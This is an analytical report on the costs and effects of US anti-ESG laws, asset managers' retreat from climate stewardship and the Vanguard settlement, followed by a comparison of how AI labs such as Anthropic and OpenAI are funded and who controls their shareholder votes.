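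The headline estimate of $300 million to $500 million follows from these figures. Texas borrowers' reliance on the five banks averaged 1.35 standard deviations, weighted by the size of their bond issues. Multiplying this by 10.7 gives an extra 14.4 basis points on the average dollar borrowed. Texas governments borrowed $31.8 billion in the eight months from September 2021 to April 2022. If the bonds run to maturity, the extra interest lasts about 11 years on average and comes to $504 million. If the borrowers repay as early as they are allowed to, it lasts about six years and comes to $284 million. Taxpayers will pay this over a decade or so, although news reports often made it sound as if it were all due within eight months.

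The true cost could be well outside this range, because Garrett and Ivanov's estimate of 10.7 basis points has a margin of error from about 2 to nearly 20. On the same assumptions, the cost might be under $100 million or over $900 million. With fewer statistical controls, the estimate falls to 6.5 basis points, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero. The result for the most reliant borrowers is more robust, since all three methods give a large and statistically significant increase.

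The exit also didn't last. Citigroup underwrote a $1.2 billion bond issue for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in April 2022, and in May JPMorgan sent the state a letter saying that it did not boycott energy companies and made its lending decisions for ordinary business reasons. Garrett and Ivanov calculated that the laws would cost $416 million a year if the banks stayed away and the higher rates eventually applied to all $289 billion of public debt in the state. Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*, a summary of the study, says it is unclear whether the banks or the state changed their behaviour.

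### The comptroller's objection

Hegar called the cost studies "erroneous and fundamentally flawed" in a June 2024 letter to two Democratic members of Congress. The Bond Buyer's *Texas, Oklahoma clap back at attacks on anti-ESG laws* quotes his argument that borrowing costs depend on each bond's size, credit quality and structure and on general interest rates, so nobody can attribute a temporary disruption even partly to the laws. He also reminded the lawmakers that oil and gas production had brought the state more than $9 billion in taxes in fiscal 2023.

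The first argument is a fair criticism of a simple before-and-after comparison, but Garrett and Ivanov's method was designed to address it. When interest rates rise, Mesquite and Pflugerville both pay more, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the laws didn't cause their result, something else must have affected only Texas borrowers who had used the five banks, and only from September 2021. The tax revenue isn't a good counterargument either, because the industry would have paid those taxes whether or not the banks had left, unless the banks' lending policies were about to shut down drilling.

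Hegar's claim that the disruption is temporary is easier to defend. Justin Marlowe, who directs a centre for municipal finance at the University of Chicago, thought the studies had shown an effect but told The Bond Buyer that researchers needed newer data to find out whether it had lasted.

Hegar's scepticism is more warranted for some of the later Texas research. In March 2024 a business group published a study estimating that Texas had lost more than $700 million in economic activity and over 3,000 jobs because of the laws (InvestmentNews, *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says*, 2024). Part of the study relied on state data that showed a rise in underwriters' fees, but the Texas Bond Review Board corrected that data two months later. The American Energy Institute, which defends the laws, said the corrected fees were in line with past years. The business group added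 a note about the data and stood by its conclusion that less competition costs borrowers money.

### Oklahoma's borrowing costs

*Legislators weren't concerned about fiscal impact of Energy Discrimination Elimination Act* (2024), a review of the record by OK Energy Today, found that Oklahoma's legislators gave little thought to how their law might affect borrowers. The state treasurer put Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo on his blacklist in 2023. Wells Fargo had to resign as lead manager of a $500 million bond sale for the state's toll roads.

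The economist Travis Roach of the University of Central Oklahoma compared bonds from Oklahoma with bonds from four states that had no anti-ESG law. The Bond Buyer's *Borrowing costs rose in the wake of Oklahoma's anti-ESG law* reports that he found borrowing costs rose by 59 basis points on $4.6 billion of debt over about 17 months, which cost $184.7 million. Backer's *Cutting off the fiscal nose* reports that a later paper by Roach and Burdina reduced the estimates slightly, to 53 basis points and $164 million. It also describes the case of Stillwater, a city that gave up street and water projects because it would have had to replace Bank of America with a lender charging 0.7 percentage points more, at an added cost of nearly $1.2 million.

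These increases are several times larger than the 14.4 basis points that Garrett and Ivanov found for the average dollar borrowed in Texas. Oklahoma's market is smaller, so it may have had fewer underwriters to spare. But Roach and Burdina measured coupon rates, the fixed interest a bond pays on its face value, which are a poorer guide to borrowing costs than yields. A city can sell a bond with a 5% coupon for more than its face value, and the extra money it receives up front offsets the higher interest. If Oklahoma's cities sold more such bonds after 2022, coupons would have risen faster than borrowing costs.

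The Oklahoma Rural Association, which opposed the law, commissioned the first study, and supporters of the law attacked it. Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs' *ESG study criticized for significant flaws, UCO prof defends work* describes a review by two economists for the American Energy Institute, who argued that Roach had not shown that the law caused the higher costs. Paul Tice, another defender of the law, noted that the average yield on Oklahoma's bonds had fallen by 14 basis points since October 2022. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because Tice attributed almost all of the movement in yields to general interest rates. His average also covers bonds already trading among investors, whereas a lack of underwriters mainly affects the price of new ones.

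Oklahoma politicians seem to have taken the costs seriously anyway. In February 2024 the state senate voted 42 to 1 to exempt local governments and school districts from the law. The treasurer's deputy acknowledged that including them had caused "unintended consequences".

The consultancy Econsult projected that similar laws would raise borrowing costs in six other states by $264 million to $708 million a year, according to Banking Exchange's *The Mounting Cost of Anti-ESG Movements*. Its figure for Oklahoma was $49 million over twelve months, well under half the annual rate that Roach found.

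### What the listed firms lost

Garrett and Ivanov estimate that the five banks lost about $54 million in revenue in Texas during the eight months, based on typical underwriting fees. Their second estimate, based on underwriters' usual profit margins, is a loss of up to $95 million. Texas borrowers lost roughly five times as much, and the underwriters who stayed presumably gained.

The loss was trivial for banks of this size. The higher estimate is about $140 million a year, while the four banks with listed shares had revenue of more than $300 billion in 2021. If investors had expected the loss to continue forever and required an 8% return, the banks' combined market value of roughly $1.1 trillion would have fallen by about $1.8 billion, or less than 0.2%, which is too small a drop for an event study to detect.

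BlackRock is the one listed firm whose shares researchers have examined closely. Rajgopal and colleagues found that its shares rose by about 2.2% in the three days around the publication of the Texas list in August 2022. A fund that tracks American financial companies rose by 1.7% over the same period, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 2022, clients also put more money into BlackRock's funds than they took out.

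If BlackRock's shares typically move 1.2% a day for unrelated reasons, a fall after a single event like this would have to be around 4%, or some $4 billion, to be detectable. Investors had also known about the law for more than a year, so the share price may already have reflected it. The small sums that states withdrew are better evidence that the list did little damage.

The forced sale of shares would have mattered even less. Suppose the six Texas funds owned 1% of American shares by value, probably an overestimate, and all excluded BlackRock, which made up about 0.25% of the market. With risk aversion of 3 and company-specific volatility of 20% a year, Merton's formula gives an increase in BlackRock's cost of capital of about 0.03 basis points.

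Rajgopal and colleagues also tested whether the listed funds avoided energy companies. The 79 listed funds that invested in American shares and had usable data held 3.51% of their assets in energy companies, less than similar funds that were not on the list. But three large Texas state funds, including the Permanent School Fund, held even less, between 1.88% and 3.05%. The Texas funds would therefore have increased their energy holdings by moving money into the blacklisted funds. The researchers concluded that the law was probably political posturing.

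That conclusion is a little too strong, because anti-ESG laws may have affected companies that were not on any blacklist. Sun and colleagues followed 2,605 companies based outside the states that had restricted their pension funds. After the laws passed, ESG scores fell by 2.5% to 3% of a standard deviation at companies where those funds owned larger stakes. The funds had sold shares in companies with high scores, usually within three quarters, and stopped supporting environmental and social proposals at shareholder meetings. The declines were concentrated among companies in Republican-leaning states. The effect is very small, but it shows that politicians in one state can put pressure on companies in another through a pension fund's shareholdings.

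Two studies find that share prices rose at the companies these laws favoured. Sun and colleagues found gains at low-scoring companies around the passage of the laws. *Value creation or political trick?* (Tang, Shi and Jiu, 2024) found that fossil-fuel companies' shares rose by 0.8% to 3.5% more than expected around the dates on which 18 states approved anti-ESG rules. The upper end of that range is hard to believe. If the Texas list did not measurably hurt BlackRock, it is unclear why a state's ban on some banks should add 3.5% to the value of an oil company that borrows from many others. Fossil-fuel shares also tend to move together with the oil price, so chance rises in the oil price around a few of those dates could produce the whole result.

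Garrett and Ivanov warned that banks might respond differently if states acted together. Texas accounts for only about a tenth of the municipal bond market, and a bank that loses it can carry on elsewhere. If all 17 states with similar laws or bills had targeted the same banks over the same policies, the banks would have had far more revenue at stake and might have found their ESG policies too expensive to keep. The states were not that coordinated in 2022. West Virginia was protecting coal, Texas was protecting guns and oil, and BlackRock was the only firm on both lists.

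## How asset managers responded to anti-ESG pressure

The blacklists cost BlackRock and the banks very little, yet the big asset managers gave up most of the practices that the officials behind the lists had objected to. Between 2021 and 2026, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street almost stopped voting for environmental and social proposals and left climate groups they had joined only a few years earlier. Vanguard also signed a contract that keeps it out of such groups until 2031.

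### How the three firms voted

Shareholders of an American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, such as a request that it publish its carbon emissions. The result rarely binds the company, but directors who ignore a popular proposal may lose votes when they next stand for election.

The table shows how many environmental and social proposals each firm supported. BlackRock's figures up to 2025 come from ESG Dive, and the latest come from the company's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). Vanguard's come from The Standard's *Vanguard joins BlackRock cuts support for shareholder items on climate social issues*, Ballotpedia's *Vanguard supported zero environmental or social shareholder proposals in latest season (2024)* (2024) and Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). State Street's come from Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting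 Trends* (2026), a study for the research firm Morningstar.

| Year | BlackRock, worldwide | Vanguard, US companies | State Street, large US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 40% | – | – |
| 2022 | 21% | 12% | – |
| 2023 | 7% | 2% | 19.0% |
| 2024 | 4% | 0 of 400 | 9.2% |
| 2025 | under 2% (7 of 358) | 0 of 241 | 5.4% |
| 2026 | 0.3% (1 of 318) | – | – |

The three columns cover different sets of companies, so they show each firm's trend better than they show which firm is stricter. BlackRock counts abstentions as support, so it may not have voted for any proposal in 2026. It said it rejected most of the 2025 proposals because the company involved already had a process for managing the risk, and many others because they were too prescriptive.

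BlackRock could still vote against directors, as it had done at ExxonMobil in 2021. But in 2025 it opposed only 74 of about 70,000 board nominations because of a company's climate disclosure or oversight.

Smaller firms also cut their support for environmental and social proposals. On average, the 50 large American managers in Stewart's study supported 31% of these proposals in 2023 and 16% in 2025. Victory Capital's support fell from 67% to 2%. Average support among all shareholders, weighted by the shares they voted, peaked at 33% in 2021. By 2025 it was 14% at the 1,500 companies in a broad S&P index.

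The three biggest managers can't have caused all of the 19-point fall in average support. They hold about a fifth of a typical large company and cast perhaps a quarter of the votes, since many small shareholders don't vote. Even if all three had gone from supporting 40% of proposals to supporting none, average support would have dropped by only 10 points, so other investors must account for the rest.

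Support for environmental and social proposals may now have stopped falling, but far fewer are reaching a vote. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) counted 147 votes on them at US companies in the latest year, 39% fewer than the year before. Conservative anti-ESG activists filed a third of these proposals, which got 1.2% support on average. Support for the rest rose from 16.8% to 18.0%, but there were fewer than 100 of them, compared with over 300 two years earlier.

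### Leaving the climate groups

Climate Action 100+ brings investors together to press the world's largest emitters. Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative promised to bring the emissions of the companies they invest in to net zero by 2050. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) reports that the Net Zero initiative once included 18 of the 20 largest American asset managers.

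Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan's asset management arm left Climate Action 100+, which was about to ask members to press companies to cut emissions, not just disclose them. BlackRock moved its Climate Action 100+ membership to its international business that same month. In January 2025, BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspended its activities within days. The initiative relaunched in February 2026 without the 2050 pledge or any of the top American managers.

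### The coal lawsuit

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in federal court in Texas, and two more states joined later. The states alleged that the managers had used their shares and their membership in climate groups to make coal companies produce less. According to Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock, Vanguard Accused of Antitrust Violations by Texas* (2024), the states blamed the resulting shortages for higher electricity bills.

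The case rests on two antitrust laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids investors from buying or using shares in ways that may substantially reduce competition, though it exempts those who hold them purely as an investment. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade.

Shared ownership matters under the first law because it changes who gains from a production cut. Suppose ten coal companies each sell 10 million tons a year at $40 a ton, and each ton costs $32 to produce. Each company earns $80 million. If one of them cuts its output by a million tons and the price rises to $40.40, its profit falls to $75.6 million, while its nine rivals earn $84 million each. An investor who owns only the company that made the cut loses money, but one who owns all ten gains because their combined profit rises by $31.6 million. If all ten make the same cut and the price rises to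 $44, each earns $108 million.

An investor with shares in every producer might therefore ask for cuts that no company would choose by itself. The second law requires an agreement, so the states pointed to the climate groups. Their complaint, as summarised in Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, called the managers' participation in these groups "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", meaning an agreement between competitors.

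This theory is hard to reconcile with the usual Republican complaint that ESG sacrifices pensioners' returns. Managers who organised a successful coal cartel would have raised the profits of the coal companies that pensioners owned. Antitrust law forbids cartels even when they benefit shareholders, so the states are entitled to make the argument. But in the same lawsuit they accused BlackRock of deceiving investors by promising that its ordinary funds would pursue only shareholder value while using all its holdings for climate goals.

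On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss the federal antitrust claims. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. Kernodle thought the states had given dozens of specific examples of pressure, such as public pledges and votes against coal companies' directors over climate disclosure. He also declined, for the time being, to treat the managers as passive investors. He allowed claims under four states' laws that BlackRock had misled consumers to go ahead, and dismissed the state antitrust claims that duplicated the federal ones.

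Judge Kernodle had only circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The managers had joined a climate group at around the same time, and he counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as further evidence. But people who share a belief often act alike without agreeing to, and the states will need more to win a trial. BlackRock called the states' theory "absurd", and State Street called it "new and dangerous", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

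The states also have to show that the pressure reduced output. S&P Global (2025) found that broader economic and logistical forces appear to have held back American coal production. The states' evidence of harm covers 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic and the jump in energy prices when Russia invaded Ukraine. Several prominent conservatives also opposed the suit because it might force the managers to sell their coal shares and hurt the industry the states wanted to protect.

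BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the states' lawsuit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to rule for them on part of it, and the states objected in April. The firms argue that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, May 2026).

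### What Vanguard agreed to

Vanguard settled with all 13 states on 25 February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million, or about 25 cents for every $100,000 it manages. Vanguard's funds own the company, so their investors ultimately bear the cost, presumably including some pensioners in the states that sued. In the *Settlement Agreement* (Missouri Attorney General, 2026), Vanguard denies any wrongdoing, and the states give up all their climate-related antitrust and consumer protection claims against it.

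The agreement's most important promises concern how Vanguard uses its shares. When Vanguard votes or talks to companies, its only aim must be its investors' financial gain, meaning the best returns over the long run. It may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, or urge any particular step to cut carbon emissions. It also may not nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders to vote a certain way.

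In another clause, Vanguard commits not to sell a company's securities, or threaten to, in order to influence what the company does. This rules out the conditional buying that Edmans and colleagues recommend, in which an investor holds only the companies that have reformed. Index funds have little room to do that anyway, so the clause changes very little for most of Vanguard's money.

Before or at the start of each meeting with a company, Vanguard must state that its funds don't intend to influence the company's strategy or control, and that its support for a director doesn't depend on the company acting on anything discussed. It may still vote and discuss governance, including how a board oversees risk and whether the company discloses material risks as securities law requires.

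Vanguard also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network. The agreement bars it from any organisation that advocates specific emissions targets or requires climate commitments from its members, and names Climate Action 100+ and the net-zero group.

Other clauses require Vanguard to try to offer voting choice by June 2027 in funds that hold at least half of its US share investments. Voting choice lets investors pick the policy for voting their portion of a fund's shares, and one option must be to vote as each company's management recommends. Vanguard will also publish its votes at least four times a year, and its stewardship team may not coordinate with outside firms that manage some of its funds.

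The limits on Vanguard's stewardship last five years, and Vanguard must continue voting choice until June 2032. The limits cover only American shares held by US-based funds that Vanguard itself advises, so a London fund can still push for emissions cuts.

The agreement also helps the states' case against the other two firms. Vanguard must hand over documents from up to eight employees for 2020 to 2024, including its communications with the climate groups, and make up to three current or former employees available for questioning. Any evidence that the managers coordinated would turn up in this material.

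### Did the settlement change anything?

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, called the deal historic and industry-changing. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advises asset managers, thinks it mostly restates existing industry practice. The firm says that managers already have a duty to act in their clients' financial interests, and that the promises not to direct companies largely follow Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules on how passive investors may behave. Paxton's office also described the voting option as an industry first, but Vanguard had launched its programme in 2023 and its rivals have their own.

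Ropes & Gray thinks the real target was membership of climate groups, and Vanguard's voting record supports this view. Vanguard had backed none of the 641 environmental and social proposals it considered in 2024 and 2025, so a promise to be passive could hardly reduce its support. Ropes & Gray doubts that a state could ban such membership without Vanguard's consent, because the First Amendment protects the right to join organisations.

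The NYU Stern centre thinks both sides are right, since the deal confirms a victory that the anti-ESG movement had mostly already won. That understates the contract's effect, because Vanguard could previously reverse its voting policy whenever its clients or the political climate changed, and now it has to wait until 2031. Its promises not to direct companies' strategy or threaten to sell shares also apply well beyond coal and climate. If Vanguard's index funds hold shares in an AI lab, Vanguard can't press the lab to adopt or drop a safety rule.

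BlackRock and State Street may be trying to keep what remains of their stewardship. NYU Stern points out that BlackRock's guidelines still favour sustainability reporting and still let it oppose directors when a board is much less varied in experience and background than its peers. NYU Stern expects the two firms to win eventually, arguing that investors have a right to express their beliefs.

### Why the managers retreated

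Lost public contracts alone explain little of how asset managers responded. The largest state withdrawals came to roughly 0.1% of BlackRock's assets, which have since grown from about $10 trillion to more than $15 trillion. But BlackRock clearly cared about its standing in Texas. It invested in a new stock exchange there and in 2026 gave $30 million to train electricians and other skilled workers, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026). Even on a generous estimate, that is more than three years of fees from the Texas school fund contract it lost in 2024. BlackRock also says its clients want more electricians for data centres, so the gift wasn't only meant to please politicians.

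Legal risk is a better explanation for asset managers' exits from climate groups than for their votes. BlackRock left the net-zero group six weeks after the coal lawsuit, but by then its support for environmental and social proposals had already fallen from over 40% to 4%, about nine-tenths of the total drop. Before the lawsuit, in August 2022, 19 Republican attorneys general had written to BlackRock to raise antitrust concerns. Its support had already halved before that letter.

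The change of federal government can explain only part of this retreat. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, BlackRock had little support left to withdraw and Vanguard had none. But the new administration has made a recovery less likely. In February 2025 the SEC let companies keep more proposals off the ballot, and in May the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states in the coal case. A White House order that December targeted proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. State Street, which still supported 19% of proposals in 2023, retreated later than the other two, so legal and federal pressure may have influenced it more.

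Investors also lost interest in ESG funds. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that $485 billion flowed into ESG and environmental funds in 2021 and $82 billion flowed out in 2025. Poor returns probably started the decline. ESG funds typically held few energy shares, which rose by more than half in 2022 while the rest of the market fell. Political attacks may also have put off some buyers, but the flow figures alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

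The flows are also an imperfect guide to what BlackRock's other clients wanted. Most of its votes come from ordinary index funds, whose investors never asked for ESG. Clients can now choose how their shares are voted, and those holding $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible index shares do so. Only $208 billion follows BlackRock's separate climate voting policy. At Vanguard, more than half a million of its more than 50 million clients chose a voting policy in 2026. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that younger investors were twice as likely as older ones to choose the ESG option. So a minority of clients want active climate voting, and most haven't expressed any preference.

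The managers attribute their falling support to worse proposals. In 2023 Vanguard said that there were more proposals, 359 compared with 290 a year earlier, and that better company disclosure had made many unnecessary. Stewart's comparison groups allow a rough test of this explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, support for all shareholder proposals, including those on governance, fell from 33.1% to 25.2% among the 50 American managers and from 60.3% to 46.7% among eight European managers. Both fell by about a quarter, although American state treasurers have much less influence over European firms.

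Some of the European firms have American clients to protect, so they aren't a clean comparison. But 601 American sustainable funds, whose investors explicitly want this kind of voting, cut their support by only a tenth, from 41.2% to 36.9%. If the proposals had become so much worse, these funds should have turned against them too. Weaker proposals probably explain part of the decline since 2023, and the rest came from managers who had no clear instructions from clients and were free to respond to pressure. This comparison doesn't cover 2021 and 2022, when BlackRock's support fell most.

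No study has cleanly divided the retreat among these causes. The closest is Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Politicization of Social Responsibility* (2024), which summarises research on institutional investors' votes on every shareholder proposal from January 2006 to June 2021. Investors were less willing to support social responsibility proposals at companies in Republican-led states. The researchers think investors feared retaliation, because state politicians can hurt a company through taxes and contracts and punish the investor through decisions about public money. An investor's clients and past returns are the same wherever a company has its headquarters, so they can't easily explain a gap between states. The data end in 2021, the year BlackRock's support peaked, so they show that politics already affected votes before the backlash but not how much of the later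 fall it caused.

### What changed at the companies

The managers' retreat probably made little difference to coal production. If economic and logistical forces were what limited production, investors' votes weren't restraining it much even in 2021, and the retreat wouldn't have raised it.

There is some evidence that conduct changed elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found that ESG scores slipped at companies whose pension-fund owners became subject to anti-ESG laws, and that those companies' accounting profits improved modestly afterwards. They think the companies were spending less on ESG projects and compliance. That is plausible, but ESG scores depend partly on what companies publish, and profits can rise for many other reasons.

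Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft still have net-zero goals and report their emissions, but those emissions are rising steeply because of new data centres. Jonas Kron of Trillium, a sustainable investment firm, told Raimonde and Maxwell that about a quarter of these companies' shareholders had recently voted for better climate disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s but more than before the 2015 Paris agreement.

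AI companies that listed or prepared to list in 2026 disclosed much less about the environment than Lyft and Rivian had. Lyft bought carbon offsets and committed to carbon neutrality before it listed in 2019. The founder of Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker, wrote in its 2021 prospectus that humanity's effect on the climate had inspired the company. By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published no emissions figures, sustainability reports or net-zero pledges, though Anthropic had joined a coalition that pays for carbon removal. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab that makes Grok, barely mentioned the environment in its prospectus. Its data centres near Memphis run on gas turbines, some without clean air permits, but this does not seem to have hurt its share sale.

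Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss such a risk if the law doesn't require it and shareholders don't ask. The missing figures don't show that the AI companies pollute more than they would have under investor pressure. These companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centres quickly, and the older technology companies built them too, despite their pledges.

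A California law requires some of the emissions disclosure that investors have stopped pressing for. From November 2026, companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue must report the worldwide emissions from their operations and energy use. Anthropic has hired staff and a carbon accounting firm to comply. But both Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing capacity from other companies, so they may be able to classify most of their emissions as their suppliers' and leave them out until 2027.

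## Who funds the AI labs and who controls their votes

Engine No. 1 could win seats on ExxonMobil's board because ExxonMobil's shareholders elect its directors, with one vote per share. Outside investors can't do this at most of the leading AI labs, because founders, a trust or a nonprofit foundation can outvote them, and some of the biggest investors have no votes. Investors without votes can still have other kinds of influence, especially if they also supply the lab's chips and computing.

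### Six companies compared

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, both went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI also filed preliminary papers in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its listing, NPR reports. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft went public long ago and fund AI largely from the profits of their other businesses.

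| Company | Main sources of money | Listed | Who can outvote outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other suppliers; venture and sovereign funds; public shareholders | 2026 | Seven founders on general matters; a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank and other private investors | No | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Private investors, then public shareholders | 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
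| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising and cloud profits | 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Advertising profits | 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of votes |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud profits | 1986 | Nobody |

The figure for Zuckerberg comes from Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Microsoft is the only one of the six where BlackRock, Vanguard and other large shareholders could together outvote management.

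Investors don't seem to penalize founders much for keeping this control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control made the companies better, because founders can insist on extra votes when their shares are in high demand, and those companies may have been stronger to begin with.

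### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
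| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

The prospectus says that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, and that the company's decisions "may not prioritize short-term financial results".

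A single Class F share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but their majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

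Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. One of the five seats was vacant at the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

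Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors, but in practice that majority is less secure. The trust chooses three of the seven directors, and the founders' majority decides the election of another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the trust and the founders fell out, whoever already held that seat would stay and could decide every close vote.

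### Can the trust stop an unsafe release?

The trust doesn't run the company. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the risk. In other cases, the trust's main power is to replace directors, which is slow and might not produce a majority.

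Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that Anthropic's trust will be a key check on the company once it is listed. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes him and a former employee who didn't believe the trust had "any meaningful power". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI, which supports his view.

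Anthropic's founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust if all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute, for example over delaying a model for extra tests. Mowshowitz also thinks the two groups together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock at the listing, an average of about $44 million each, though it was very unevenly spread. A safety decision that took 5% off the share price would cost the average employee about $2.2 million. Outside investors who can't win a vote might therefore still influence one, because their selling lowers the wealth of people who can. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its caution, and because all seven founders must agree, a single founder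 can protect the trust.

Outside shareholders have little power to defend the trust either. To enforce its terms in court, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size after listing, that would be a stake of very roughly $100 billion. Only the largest index managers are likely to hold close to that much, and they have mostly stopped pressing companies on matters like this.

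Public benefit status is vague in a different way, because nobody has said how much profit a given benefit to humanity is worth. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, but members of the public cannot, even if they think the company has been reckless. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

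Public benefit corporation status is still useful to a cautious board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in 2022. The price was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that the directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of Musk. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other things against the price. At Anthropic, a bidder would also need the founders' votes.

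Anthropic says the arrangement gives directors room to make decisions that investors would resist. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as a board with the right incentives "at key junctures" where the board's decisions have consequences far beyond the company. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. He also argued that the money raised made it easier for the company to do the right thing.

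Both sides may be right, because these arrangements protect Anthropic's safety positions well against a hostile fund manager or state treasurer, but much less against the founders if they change their minds.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's structure gives its nonprofit overseer more formal power. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director. The Foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. In the restructuring, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI presented the restructuring as a way to keep the nonprofit in charge while giving it money for charitable work.

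Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the guardians have too much power over investors and may still fail to protect safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes Fried's paper with Idan Reiter on the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever's shares fell by 8% within a week, and several states sold almost $1 billion of its securities from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the board's wishes.

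The states' sales can't explain much of that fall. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so they sold less than 1% of it. The company also warned of rising costs and thinner margins that same week. The case is better evidence that a parent company will try to bypass guardians who embarrass it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fried points out that they harmed investors and ended up with less influence over safety than before.

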